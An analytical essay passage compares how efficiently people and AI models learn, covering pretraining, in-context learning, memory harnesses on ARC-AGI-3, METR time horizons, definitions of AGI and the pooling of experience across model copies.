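A program with an average near 1 can still play some games much better or much worse than a person. Feigenbaum and colleagues average only the middle half of the results, which keeps a few enormous scores from dominating but also leaves out the worst failures. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) found that none of the eight other programs it compared beat the human player in more than 11 of the 26 games. The benchmark also excludes games that require advanced exploration or memory, which are especially hard for programs of this kind.

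On the 26 games included, such a program may be a more efficient learner than a person by Chollet's formula, which gives a learner a lower score the more prior knowledge it has. The program started with random weights, while the person could recognise a ladder or an enemy at once. But researchers have spent years improving their methods on these games, so the programs' designs may contain a good deal of knowledge about how to learn them. Nobody has measured how much that knowledge helps, so it isn't clear whether the person or the program started with the greater advantage.

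### Whether pretraining counts

People who consider language models slow learners usually count pretraining as experience. The BabyLM results support them, because models trained on only as many words as a child encounters remain far behind children in knowledge of the world. It would also be odd to call a model pretrained on billions of French words a quick learner of French grammar just because it needs no further training in French.

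Counting all of a model's pretraining as experience for one new task is unfair, because most of the text has nothing to do with the task and the same pretraining helps with thousands of others. Similarly, people measuring how quickly an apprentice learns to weld don't count the apprentice's childhood.

Others treat pretraining as the counterpart of evolution and upbringing combined. A newborn inherits a brain that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have prepared for learning, while a new network starts with random weights. On this view, pretraining brings the network to roughly the same point as an educated adult, and a fair comparison starts when both are given a new task.

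A serious objection to the part of this argument about evolution is that the genome is too small for evolution to have stored nearly as much knowledge in it as pretraining stores in a model's weights. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes about 775 megabytes in total. A language model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, about 260 times as much. The genome is also far too small to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019.

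A defender can reply that a small genome may still contain very valuable information. The code that defines a network and its training method is also tiny compared with the trained weights, yet it strongly affects how well the network learns. The genome could contain rules for growing a brain that learns quickly and pays attention to faces, voices and moving objects. Zador himself used the bottleneck to argue that animals inherit much useful structure in compressed form.

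This reply shows that evolution matters, but it makes evolution more comparable to a network's design than to its pretraining. Pretraining produces a general ability to learn from examples, which evolution and early childhood may give to people. It also stores facts about chemistry, French and computer programming, which people have to learn through experience. The comparison with evolution therefore gives no reason to exclude those facts when counting a model's earlier experience.

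A person's upbringing is a better match for the facts a model learns in pretraining, and an employer choosing between a person and a model may reasonably ignore both upbringing and pretraining. But a test that starts after pretraining measures learning only if the task is new to the model. If the answer was in the training text, the model may only be recalling it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have the same problem, since a model may have practised on similar ones.

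### Moving the starting line

The choice of when to start counting experience can reverse which learner appears to need less of it. Suppose that a graduate and a language model learn a newly invented programming language to the same standard. The graduate needs 100,000 words of manuals and examples, and the model needs 20,000. Before that, the graduate had heard or read 350 million words, and the model had been pretrained on 10 trillion. The model therefore needs fewer words if only the manuals and examples count, but the graduate needs fewer if earlier experience is included.

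| Where counting starts | Graduate | Model | Who needed fewer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page of the manual | 100,000 | 20,000 | Model, by a factor of 5 |
| Birth, or random weights | 350.1 million | 10 trillion | Graduate, by a factor of about 29,000 |

One compromise is to divide the earlier words among all the tasks they help with. If the graduate learns 1,000 such tasks in a lifetime, each task uses 350,000 earlier words and 100,000 new ones, or 450,000 in total. The model's total per task falls below this once its pretraining has helped with about 23 million tasks. No person could learn that many, but copies of a popular model could, each in its own session. A model that hardly anyone used would never reach that number, even if it learned each task from as few new words as the popular model.

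## Whether a finished model still learns

When a model learns a new programming language from a manual in one session, its weights stay fixed. Such learning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system stops learning once its developers release it. Ng (2025) gives a plain example of this idea in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, imagining a language model that reliably solves some kind of problem and then has its weights fixed and all randomness removed from its answers. Ng considers this system intelligent but "clearly incapable of learning", because it can't update its internal state.

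Removing the randomness makes no difference to whether a model can learn. A program that fits a straight line to data can be deterministic and still find a better line when it gets more data. Fixing the weights matters more, but a language model can keep new information outside them. Ng also relates learning ability to a change in performance, and by that standard a model that solves more problems at the end of a session than at the start has learned something.

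There are four places where a system built on a language model can keep new information.

| Place | How it works | How long it lasts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current input | The network processes it together with each new question | Until the session ends or software cuts the text | Space runs out, and long inputs make models less reliable |
| Notes or files | The model writes them and reads them later | Until someone deletes them | Old mistakes stay in them |
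| Searchable store | The model or its harness looks up relevant items | Until someone deletes them | The search misses what matters |
| Weights | Further training changes how the network responds to everything | Until later training changes them again | New training damages older skills |

### Learning a rule from the input

Suppose a user shows a model how a warehouse codes its goods. A blue cup is puc4, a red lamp is pmal3 and a green jug is guj5. The user then asks for the code of a yellow pen. The rule is to spell the object backwards and then put the number of letters in the colour at the end, so the answer is nep6. The blue cup alone would not be enough to work out the rule, because the 4 could be the same in every code or could be one more than the number of letters in "cup". The code for the red lamp rules out both, because it ends in 3 and "lamp" has four letters.

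The model computes P(answer | input, θ), where θ is its weights. Training changes θ, whereas the warehouse examples change only the input. The examples might raise the probability of nep6 from almost nothing to 0.95. If the user asks about the yellow pen in a new session without the examples, the probability is back to almost nothing.

The best-known evidence on how in-context learning works comes from a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied attention heads, parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If "lamp" followed "red" earlier, an induction head makes "lamp" more likely after the next "red". In-context learning improved abruptly at the same stage of training as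 these heads formed, and removing them from small models greatly weakened it. For large models, the researchers' only evidence was that the two changes happened at the same time.

Simple copying can't produce nep6, which appears nowhere in the input. Shivam Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can do more than copy. They trained a network on lists of number pairs, each list generated by a different random linear rule. With its weights fixed, the network then predicted the next value in a new list about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues later showed that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, on examples in its input. Both teams trained small networks specifically for these problems, so large language models may work differently.

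Some apparent in-context learning is only recognition of a familiar task. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples of a classification task, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy hardly fell, because the models had mostly used the examples to identify the task. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models could also follow examples with every label reversed, which smaller models mostly failed to do. To follow reversed labels, a model has to use the labels in the examples even when they contradict its earlier training. The warehouse task also requires using the examples, since a model shown random codes would have no rule to find.

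### How much a history of earlier work helps

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems get better at a job by doing it. In one of its six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, and scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of the data changes format. In another, the system keeps a map of radio transmitters over 90 scans and has to remember the ones that have gone silent.

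To separate learning from existing competence, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting every problem afresh:

gain = (average score with history − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If a system averages 0.4 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.6, or 25%. The best system achieved about this gain.

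| Form of memory | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Searchable store (Mem0) | – | 20.2% |
| The model's own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports only the weaker claim that the dedicated systems showed no clear advantage. Mem0 matched the full history on gain, and GPT-5.4's result with the full history had a margin of error of about nine points either way. Gains also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The leading system improved clearly at sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but hardly at all at poker, programming in an unfamiliar codebase or comparing medical studies. Systems often stuck with an early mistake even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

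Keeping everything in the input also has a practical limit. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PRO-LONG* that models can now accept a million tokens or more, but that long inputs remain expensive and tend to worsen performance. A system that works for months needs somewhere else to store what it finds out.

### Notes and files

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines what a model with fixed weights writes in its files. The agent played ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games by writing and running short programs. Its only memory from one turn to the next was its own files, although its programs could also search a complete log that the harness kept. In the best of seven runs, with Claude Opus 5, the agent finished all 183 levels and scored 99.95%.

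Over the seven runs, the agent abandoned 74% of the programs it had written before a change of level. Most contained details of one level, such as the size of the board, and were useless on the next. But the agent often wrote the general rules out again in a new program. In one game, it kept the five functions that expressed the rules and replaced the four that described the old level. It had separated the game's general rules from the details of one level, which is a good part of learning a game.

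The agent handled its written notes less well. It added corrections without deleting the claims they corrected, so contradictions accumulated and it had to check the log to settle them. The worst mistakes came from numbers that were right on one level and wrong on the next. The agent eventually solved this by rewriting a program so that the agent had to supply the number each time.

An earlier version of the agent relied on prose summaries and had no such safeguard. It guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "confirmed mechanics" and treated it as a fact from then on. Unlike people, who forget things they need, an agent with files is more likely to have trouble because it keeps things it should drop.

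### Searchable stores

A searchable store usually converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This fails if the useful passage doesn't resemble the question. For example, a question about a late delivery may need a note about a public holiday.

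Fox and colleagues instead used a harness that records every move and every resulting board, and the model searches this log with programs it writes itself. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, this raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points across several models. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% without the log to 41.2% with it. But when the model could only read the log, without searching it or running programs, it scored 23.1%, no better than an agent with all the usual tools and no log.

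The researchers also tested learning from one game to the next in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row. The average of its best scores was 24.5% with a log kept across all five games and 13.5% without one. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, because both versions had five. But the log also helps within a single game, and because all five games used the same random seed, some of the benefit may have come from remembering a particular dungeon. Two more tests, one with the log wiped between games and one with a new dungeon each game, would not be hard to run, and together they would show how much general skill the agent had carried over.

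Some memory seems to be much better than none on longer jobs. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays and found that every form of memory beat having none. But adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had one lowered the score in 11 of 50 combinations. One harness had a small built-in memory that rejected new facts once it was full, so it never stored most of them.

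### Changing the weights

Further training could build new knowledge into the network itself, but it can also damage what the network already does well. This damage, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because the network uses the same weights for many skills.

A network with two weights can show how learning a new problem may undo an old one. Its output is w₁·a + w₂·b, and training has set both weights to 1, so it correctly answers 2 when a and b are both 1. A developer then trains it to answer 3 when a is 1 and b is 0. Because b is 0, w₂ has no effect on the error and stays at 1, while w₁ rises to 3. The network now gets the new problem right but answers 4 to the old one. It has enough capacity to solve both, with weights of 3 and −1, and training on both together would find those weights. It lost the old answer because it was trained only on the new problem.

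In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network to add one to small numbers, and it lost that skill while learning to add two. Developers can reduce this kind of forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, protecting the weights that older skills depend on, or putting new knowledge into separate weights.

How much a model forgets when it learns new facts depends on how it is trained. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small language model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all its weights, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common technique called LoRA. When they changed only the parts of a special memory layer that the new facts used most, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. A model whose score fell by 11% with every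 round of training would still not stay useful for long.

In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own training material. After training on what it had written about a passage, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without access to the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Its accuracy on earlier passages still declined as it trained on new ones.

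Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes a model's weights, so their results don't show whether such methods would work better than giving the model a long input or a file of notes. The best results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 came from models whose weights stayed fixed.

### One model, two memories

Testers ran the same models on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses, which made the benchmark an experiment on memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it keeps, much as Drexler's expert with amnesia might rely on a notebook. A second harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long (compaction). The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal.

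| Model | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's two scores are its best in each harness, and they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At high effort the gap is wider, with 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. More effort helped a lot in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. On games it solved in both harnesses at the same level of effort, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. Much of its extra thinking in the standard harness probably went into working out things it had already worked out.

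OpenAI had found this problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. It published only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

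The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. The comparison favors Sol because the official scores come from private games, which seem to be harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

Chollet replied that OpenAI's settings were fair. He objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that allowing such settings could make comparisons between companies uneven, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

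### Whether the model or the harness deserves the credit

TNW credits the harness with Astra's near-perfect score because the weights were the same in both runs. The harness does explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but this doesn't show that it could have done as well with another model. Wu and colleagues used the same basic design with several models.

| Model in Wu and colleagues' agent | Score on the public games |
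|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (three runs) | 97% to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model (three runs) | 7% to 8% |

The runs also differed in their instructions and in how many actions the agent could plan at once, so the comparison is rough. But differences this large suggest that a good memory helps a strong model much more than a weak one. If model and memory interact this way, as ability and practice may in chess players, nobody can divide the score into a part due to the model and a part due to the memory.

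Makers of harnesses have a reason to credit the harness with a large share of the result. Strands Agents, which publishes open-source software for building agents, reports that its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The lower figure is the official score on private games, while the higher one matches the best run by Wu and colleagues, who used Strands software on the public games. Some of the difference may therefore come from the games.

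The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players kept their memories between moves and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The standard harness tests how well a model can judge what it will need later and write it down, which is also worth knowing. People need the same skill when they hand over a job at the end of a shift.

Neither harness tests whether a model improves from one game to the next, because every game starts without any record of the others. A model that scores 100% has learned dozens of games, but it retains nothing from one game when it starts the next.

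### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in 2025 that this kind of forgetting severely limits what models are worth to an employer. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes his summary. He thought it was hard to get humanlike labour out of language models, in large part because they lack continual learning. He rejected the view that big companies have been slow to transform their work with the models because their managers are set in their ways. He rated models about five out of ten at simple writing and editing jobs for his podcast, and could not coach them to do better as he would have coached an employee.

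Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child normally tries to play a note, hears how it sounds and adjusts. He imagined a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. However good the instructions became, no student would learn to play from them. He accepted that a model can become quite useful partway through a session, but said that its understanding of the job disappears when the session ends.

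One reply is that users can do much of the remembering. Daniel Miessler argued in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that the limits Patel ran into exist only for people who don't make full use of the tools. The results from 2026 suggest that he was partly right. Changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's score, and a searchable log helped every model that Fox and colleagues tried. But Asawa and colleagues set up their memory systems carefully, and the best still captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. The models they used are several generations old, so current ones may do better.

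The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Patel, was less pessimistic about the pace of progress. He observed that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem stays solved. Like the ease of copying software that Drexler pointed to, this is an advantage over a human workforce. It helps most with jobs that people can describe in instructions, but Patel's complaint was about skills that people can't explain this way.

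Patel had also doubted that a written summary could preserve what a worker picks up from experience, except in fields such as programming where most of the work is already text. Compaction has since worked very well on ARC-AGI-3, but this does little to resolve his doubt, because a model can write down the game's grid of coloured cells exactly, and a few rules explain everything that happens on it. A worker's sense of which clients would be offended by a blunt email is much harder to write down.

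A company could also collect what many copies of a model have learned at work and train the next version on it, as Drexler expected manufacturers of self-driving cars to do. Patel himself has come to expect something like this. Each new version would then know more about accounting or law in general. It would be less likely to know one firm's habits, because clients may not want their private information in a model that their competitors use. Weeks or months would pass before the model could benefit from its own mistakes, and the developer would have to keep the new training from damaging old skills.

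### What survives of the separation

Drexler's claim that learning is optional for machines holds up well. ARC Prize let Astra keep its reasoning in one set of runs and withheld it in another by changing the software, which nobody can do to a healthy person. But going without learning hurts performance when part of the job is finding out how something works. Astra scored 37 percentage points lower when it couldn't keep its reasoning.

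A system with fixed weights can still learn, contrary to Ng's claim, unless it also loses its input and its files after every answer. A model that works out a warehouse's codes from three examples has gained knowledge from experience, even if it keeps that knowledge for only ten minutes.

Still, this differs from the way an expert improves. If a model starts every session afresh, its competence rises during each session and returns to the same level before the next. Notes and searchable stores raise that starting level by giving the model prior knowledge of the job, but they may do less to speed up its learning. Years of practice change what a chess master sees in a position, and so how quickly the master can learn another one. A model with notes on a thousand positions has to find and read the relevant ones every time.

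How much it matters whether a finished model still learns depends on the work. A bookkeeping system may need only a page of accurate notes to follow forty of a firm's rules. But notes would be of little use for a skill that takes practice, such as playing the saxophone, if the learner had to start from scratch every morning.

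## How the verdict changes with what is compared

An employer who asks whether a model could replace a bookkeeper usually has a particular bookkeeper in mind, and the answer depends partly on how long that person has worked for the firm. Published comparisons of people and machines also depend on the choice of a human reference, the person or group whose result the machine has to match. How much these people know at the start differs greatly from one comparison to another.

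| Comparison | Human reference | What the person already knows | Best machine result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings | World-class grandmaster | Chess, from many years of practice | Stockfish is nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Member of the public playing a game for the first time | Nothing about that game | 81.2% in the standard setup, 100% when the model keeps its reasoning |
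| METR's time horizon | Skilled professional | The field, but often not the project | Succeeds half the time at tasks that take the person 27 hours |

Chess ratings compare only competence. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to comparing learning, because the person and the machine are both supposed to be new to its games.

Comparing the same machine with different people could change each result. Suppose the ARC-AGI-3 baseline for a level is 10 moves, set by first-time players, and people who have practised the level need only 8. A system that takes 10 moves would score 100% against the first-time players but 64% against the practised ones. In chess, a comparison at equal experience would favour people. After the first 500 of its 44 million training games, AlphaZero would probably have lost to almost anyone who had played 500 games.

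### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. To find it, researchers give a model many tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

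P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 75% of nine-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks. These hours are the time a person would take, and the model may finish a 27-hour task much faster.

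*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The time-horizon measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people who had expertise in the relevant field but often lacked the background that someone on the project would have. They also compared outside contractors with a project's own maintainers, the programmers who look after its code, on problems from METR's software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The researchers suggested that time horizons are best understood in terms of how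 long the work takes a person with little knowledge of the project.

If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a horizon of 27 hours measured against newcomers would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours against maintainers. At the current rate of doubling, that difference equals 8 to 15 months of progress. But the ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, because a contractor who spends weeks on a project gets to know it.

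Both human references are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Neither the model nor the contractor has worked on the project before, so comparing them keeps knowledge of the project roughly equal and partly measures how quickly each can learn unfamiliar code. A company that already employs the maintainer wants to know who will fix the fault sooner, so the maintainer's experience should count in that comparison.

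Human time can also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a machine. Suppose one task takes a contractor nine hours of reading and one hour of repair, and another takes ten hours of hard thought. METR's scale treats them as equally difficult, but the first may be much easier for a model that can read a whole codebase in minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human times with the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than shorter ones. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

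The human times are uncertain too. In January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR also averages only successful human attempts, much as ARC-AGI-3's baseline leaves out players who didn't finish. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

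The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these calculations, because an error that changes every horizon by the same proportion doesn't change how fast they grow. The doubling time could change more if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check. The evidence for rapid progress is therefore better than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

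### Horizons at work

Companies' own records give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents inside the company completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A METR-style curve fitted to the October figures would reach 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as evidence that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do, because they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

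Naam is right that a company can't read off METR's chart how long a job it can hand over. But the two horizons may be based on different kinds of human worker. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a twelvefold gap is within the range METR found between contractors and maintainers. The tasks also differ, and success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those involving writing code for running finished models. Timing newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's tasks would show how much of the gap comes from knowledge of the project.

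Models have more trouble when success depends on judgement. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people tested. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That task set an especially high standard, since METR's staff know better than almost anyone which evaluations METR still needs. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

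### Definitions of general AI

The verdict on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived also depends on what is compared. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, then uses them to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the last column of the table adds later developments.

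| What the definition rewards | Was the claim established in 2024–2025? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performing better than people at many tasks | Yes | Met for a wider range of tasks |
| Doing most paid work | Undecided | Still not shown |
| Reaching a set level of skill across many fields | No | Met in much of software, but not across the board |
| Having the full profile of human abilities | No | Depends partly on what counts as memory |
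| Acquiring new skills efficiently | No | Nearly met on ARC-AGI-3, if the games were new to the models |

The performance definition is the easiest to meet because it doesn't specify which tasks to test or which people to compare the machine with. Aguilera Briones points out that the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert and the whole of humanity set different thresholds. Someone who wants to announce AGI can therefore choose both the tasks and the people after seeing the results. He also asks who wrote each definition, who profits from a particular verdict and who may change the rules later. A company's financial interest is a good reason for somebody else to do the judging, though it doesn't make the company's definition wrong.

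The economic definition requires systems that can do most economically valuable work, not just parts of it. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research, even though agents complete nearly half of the shorter tasks. The wording of such a definition greatly affects forecasts. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the date for even odds of fully automating labour was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

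Google DeepMind's scheme of skill levels calls a system "Competent AGI" only if it is at least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The label therefore requires both competence and learning ability. METR's results suggest that models have reached this level in many software tasks, but the weaker results on judgement are a reason not to generalise from software to other tasks.

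Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took the profile approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divided this into ten abilities, each worth 10 points, from the psychological tradition that grew out of Cattell's work. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored 0 for storing new long-term memories and 4 for retrieving stored knowledge, which includes not making things up.

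This scoring gives learning little weight. Drexler's expert with amnesia could get as many as 90 points, since losing the ability to store memories lowers the score by at most 10. Hendrycks and his colleagues warned that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. Adding up the points assumes that abilities contribute separately, but someone leading a two-year project needs memory for nearly all their other abilities to be useful.

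Current models store nothing in their weights during ordinary use, so they would still do badly on memory if only the weights counted. A model could do much better if it were tested with a searchable log. Hendrycks and his colleagues treat long inputs and external search as ways of making up for a missing ability. That is reasonable for describing the model itself, but an employer would use the model together with its files.

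ARC-AGI, like Chollet's definition, emphasises acquiring skills, and this is where the evidence has changed most. The best competition score Aguilera Briones cites, from 2025, is far below those of 2026. The recent results meet the test's standard in its most favourable setup, but they don't show that the models satisfy Chollet's definition, because the models may have practised on similar games.

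### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single score combining all these definitions would be arbitrary. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Measuring this ability with one number requires dividing the possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type matters. A different but equally sensible division could produce a very different number.

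Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, have little working memory and forget much of what they learn. A scale based on the tasks people favour will tend to rank human-like minds highly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", sometimes showing superhuman insight and making elementary mistakes in the same field. Silly mistakes and high IQ scores are therefore both weak evidence about a system's general ability.

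An IQ score is more informative about a person than about a machine, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. That link between the test and other abilities needn't hold for a machine. Chollet made the same point about skill at chess.

Chen takes the opposite view and proposes a single definition, so that "more intelligent" means the same thing whether it compares two people or two AI systems. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. But a weather model is much better than a salesperson at predicting rain and much worse at predicting what customers will do. Someone still has to decide which predictions matter, which is a form of Thorndike's question "To learn what?"

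Some comparisons are possible without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superhuman machines largely avoid the problem of choosing weights because they require a machine to surpass people at practically everything. The weights matter when each side is better at some tasks, as people and machines are now.

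Learning ability makes the comparison harder, because two systems can be equally good at every task today and still differ in how quickly they would learn a new one. Assigning weights to today's tasks doesn't determine how much that difference should count.

### Pooling the experience of many copies

Comparisons of learning often set one person against one machine, but a machine can have many copies. Suppose a skill takes a person 10,000 hours of practice, and a machine needs 1,000 times as many. If N copies practise at once and share everything they learn, the time by the clock is:

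time = 10,000 × 1,000 / N

A million copies of the machine, practising at the same time, can complete its 10 million hours of practice in 10 hours. A person who needs 10,000 hours and practises for 2,000 hours a year takes five years. The machine finishes far sooner even though it learns far less from each hour. It has this advantage whenever the number of copies exceeds the ratio of its practice hours to the person's, which here is 1,000.

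The calculation assumes that every hour adds something new. A million copies that drive down the same empty road collect a million nearly identical recordings. If only one hour in 100 contains anything the other copies haven't already recorded, the machine needs 100 times as much practice, so the 10 hours become 1,000.

Some lessons also have to come in order. A chess player can't practise winning endgames that arise from good openings before learning to play good openings. If a share s of the machine's practice has to happen one hour after another, the formula becomes:

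time = 10,000,000 × [s + (1 − s) / N]

If s is just 0.1%, a million copies need about 10,010 hours, slightly more than the person does. Working day and night, the machine would still finish in about 14 months, but adding more copies would hardly shorten that time.

AlphaZero had a long sequence of this kind. According to Silver and colleagues, its chess training consisted of 700,000 updates to the weights, each building on the one before. Training took only nine hours because the computer could generate games fast enough for about 20 updates a second. If every update had needed to wait a day for results from the outside world, training would have taken more than 1,900 years. Developers could use fewer, larger updates, but they couldn't combine them all into one.

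The speed of feedback can matter more than the number of copies of a program. In ten hours, a million copies of a lending program could approve an enormous number of loans, but there would be no data yet on which borrowers default. If good judgement took 20 rounds of lending, each with a year's wait before the rules could be revised, it would take 20 years. Human lenders would have to wait as long for each round, though the program could learn more from each one because it would have more loans to compare.

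Finally, the calculation assumes that the copies can combine what they learn. Copying a finished program is easy, as Drexler emphasised, but merging a million programs that have each learned something different is hard. Developers would normally collect the records and train one new version on them, which takes time not counted in the 10 hours. The new version may also lose old skills. Some experience is also of little use elsewhere, such as knowing which of one firm's clients always pay late.

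When copying works, it also changes whether people or the machine need more experience in total. Training a million people for 10,000 hours each takes 10 billion hours. The machine needs its 10 million hours only once, and every copy then has the skill. That is 1,000 times as much practice as one person needs, but a thousandth of the total for a million people. The totals are equal at 1,000 people.

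### How quickly machines could surpass people

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala uses studies of human experts to ask how fast a machine could become superhuman. Sotala describes expertise as a store of mental representations, such as chunks in chess. Experts use these representations to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what is likely to happen next. They also use them to simulate the results of an action, as a firefighter might imagine where a rescue harness would press on someone's body.

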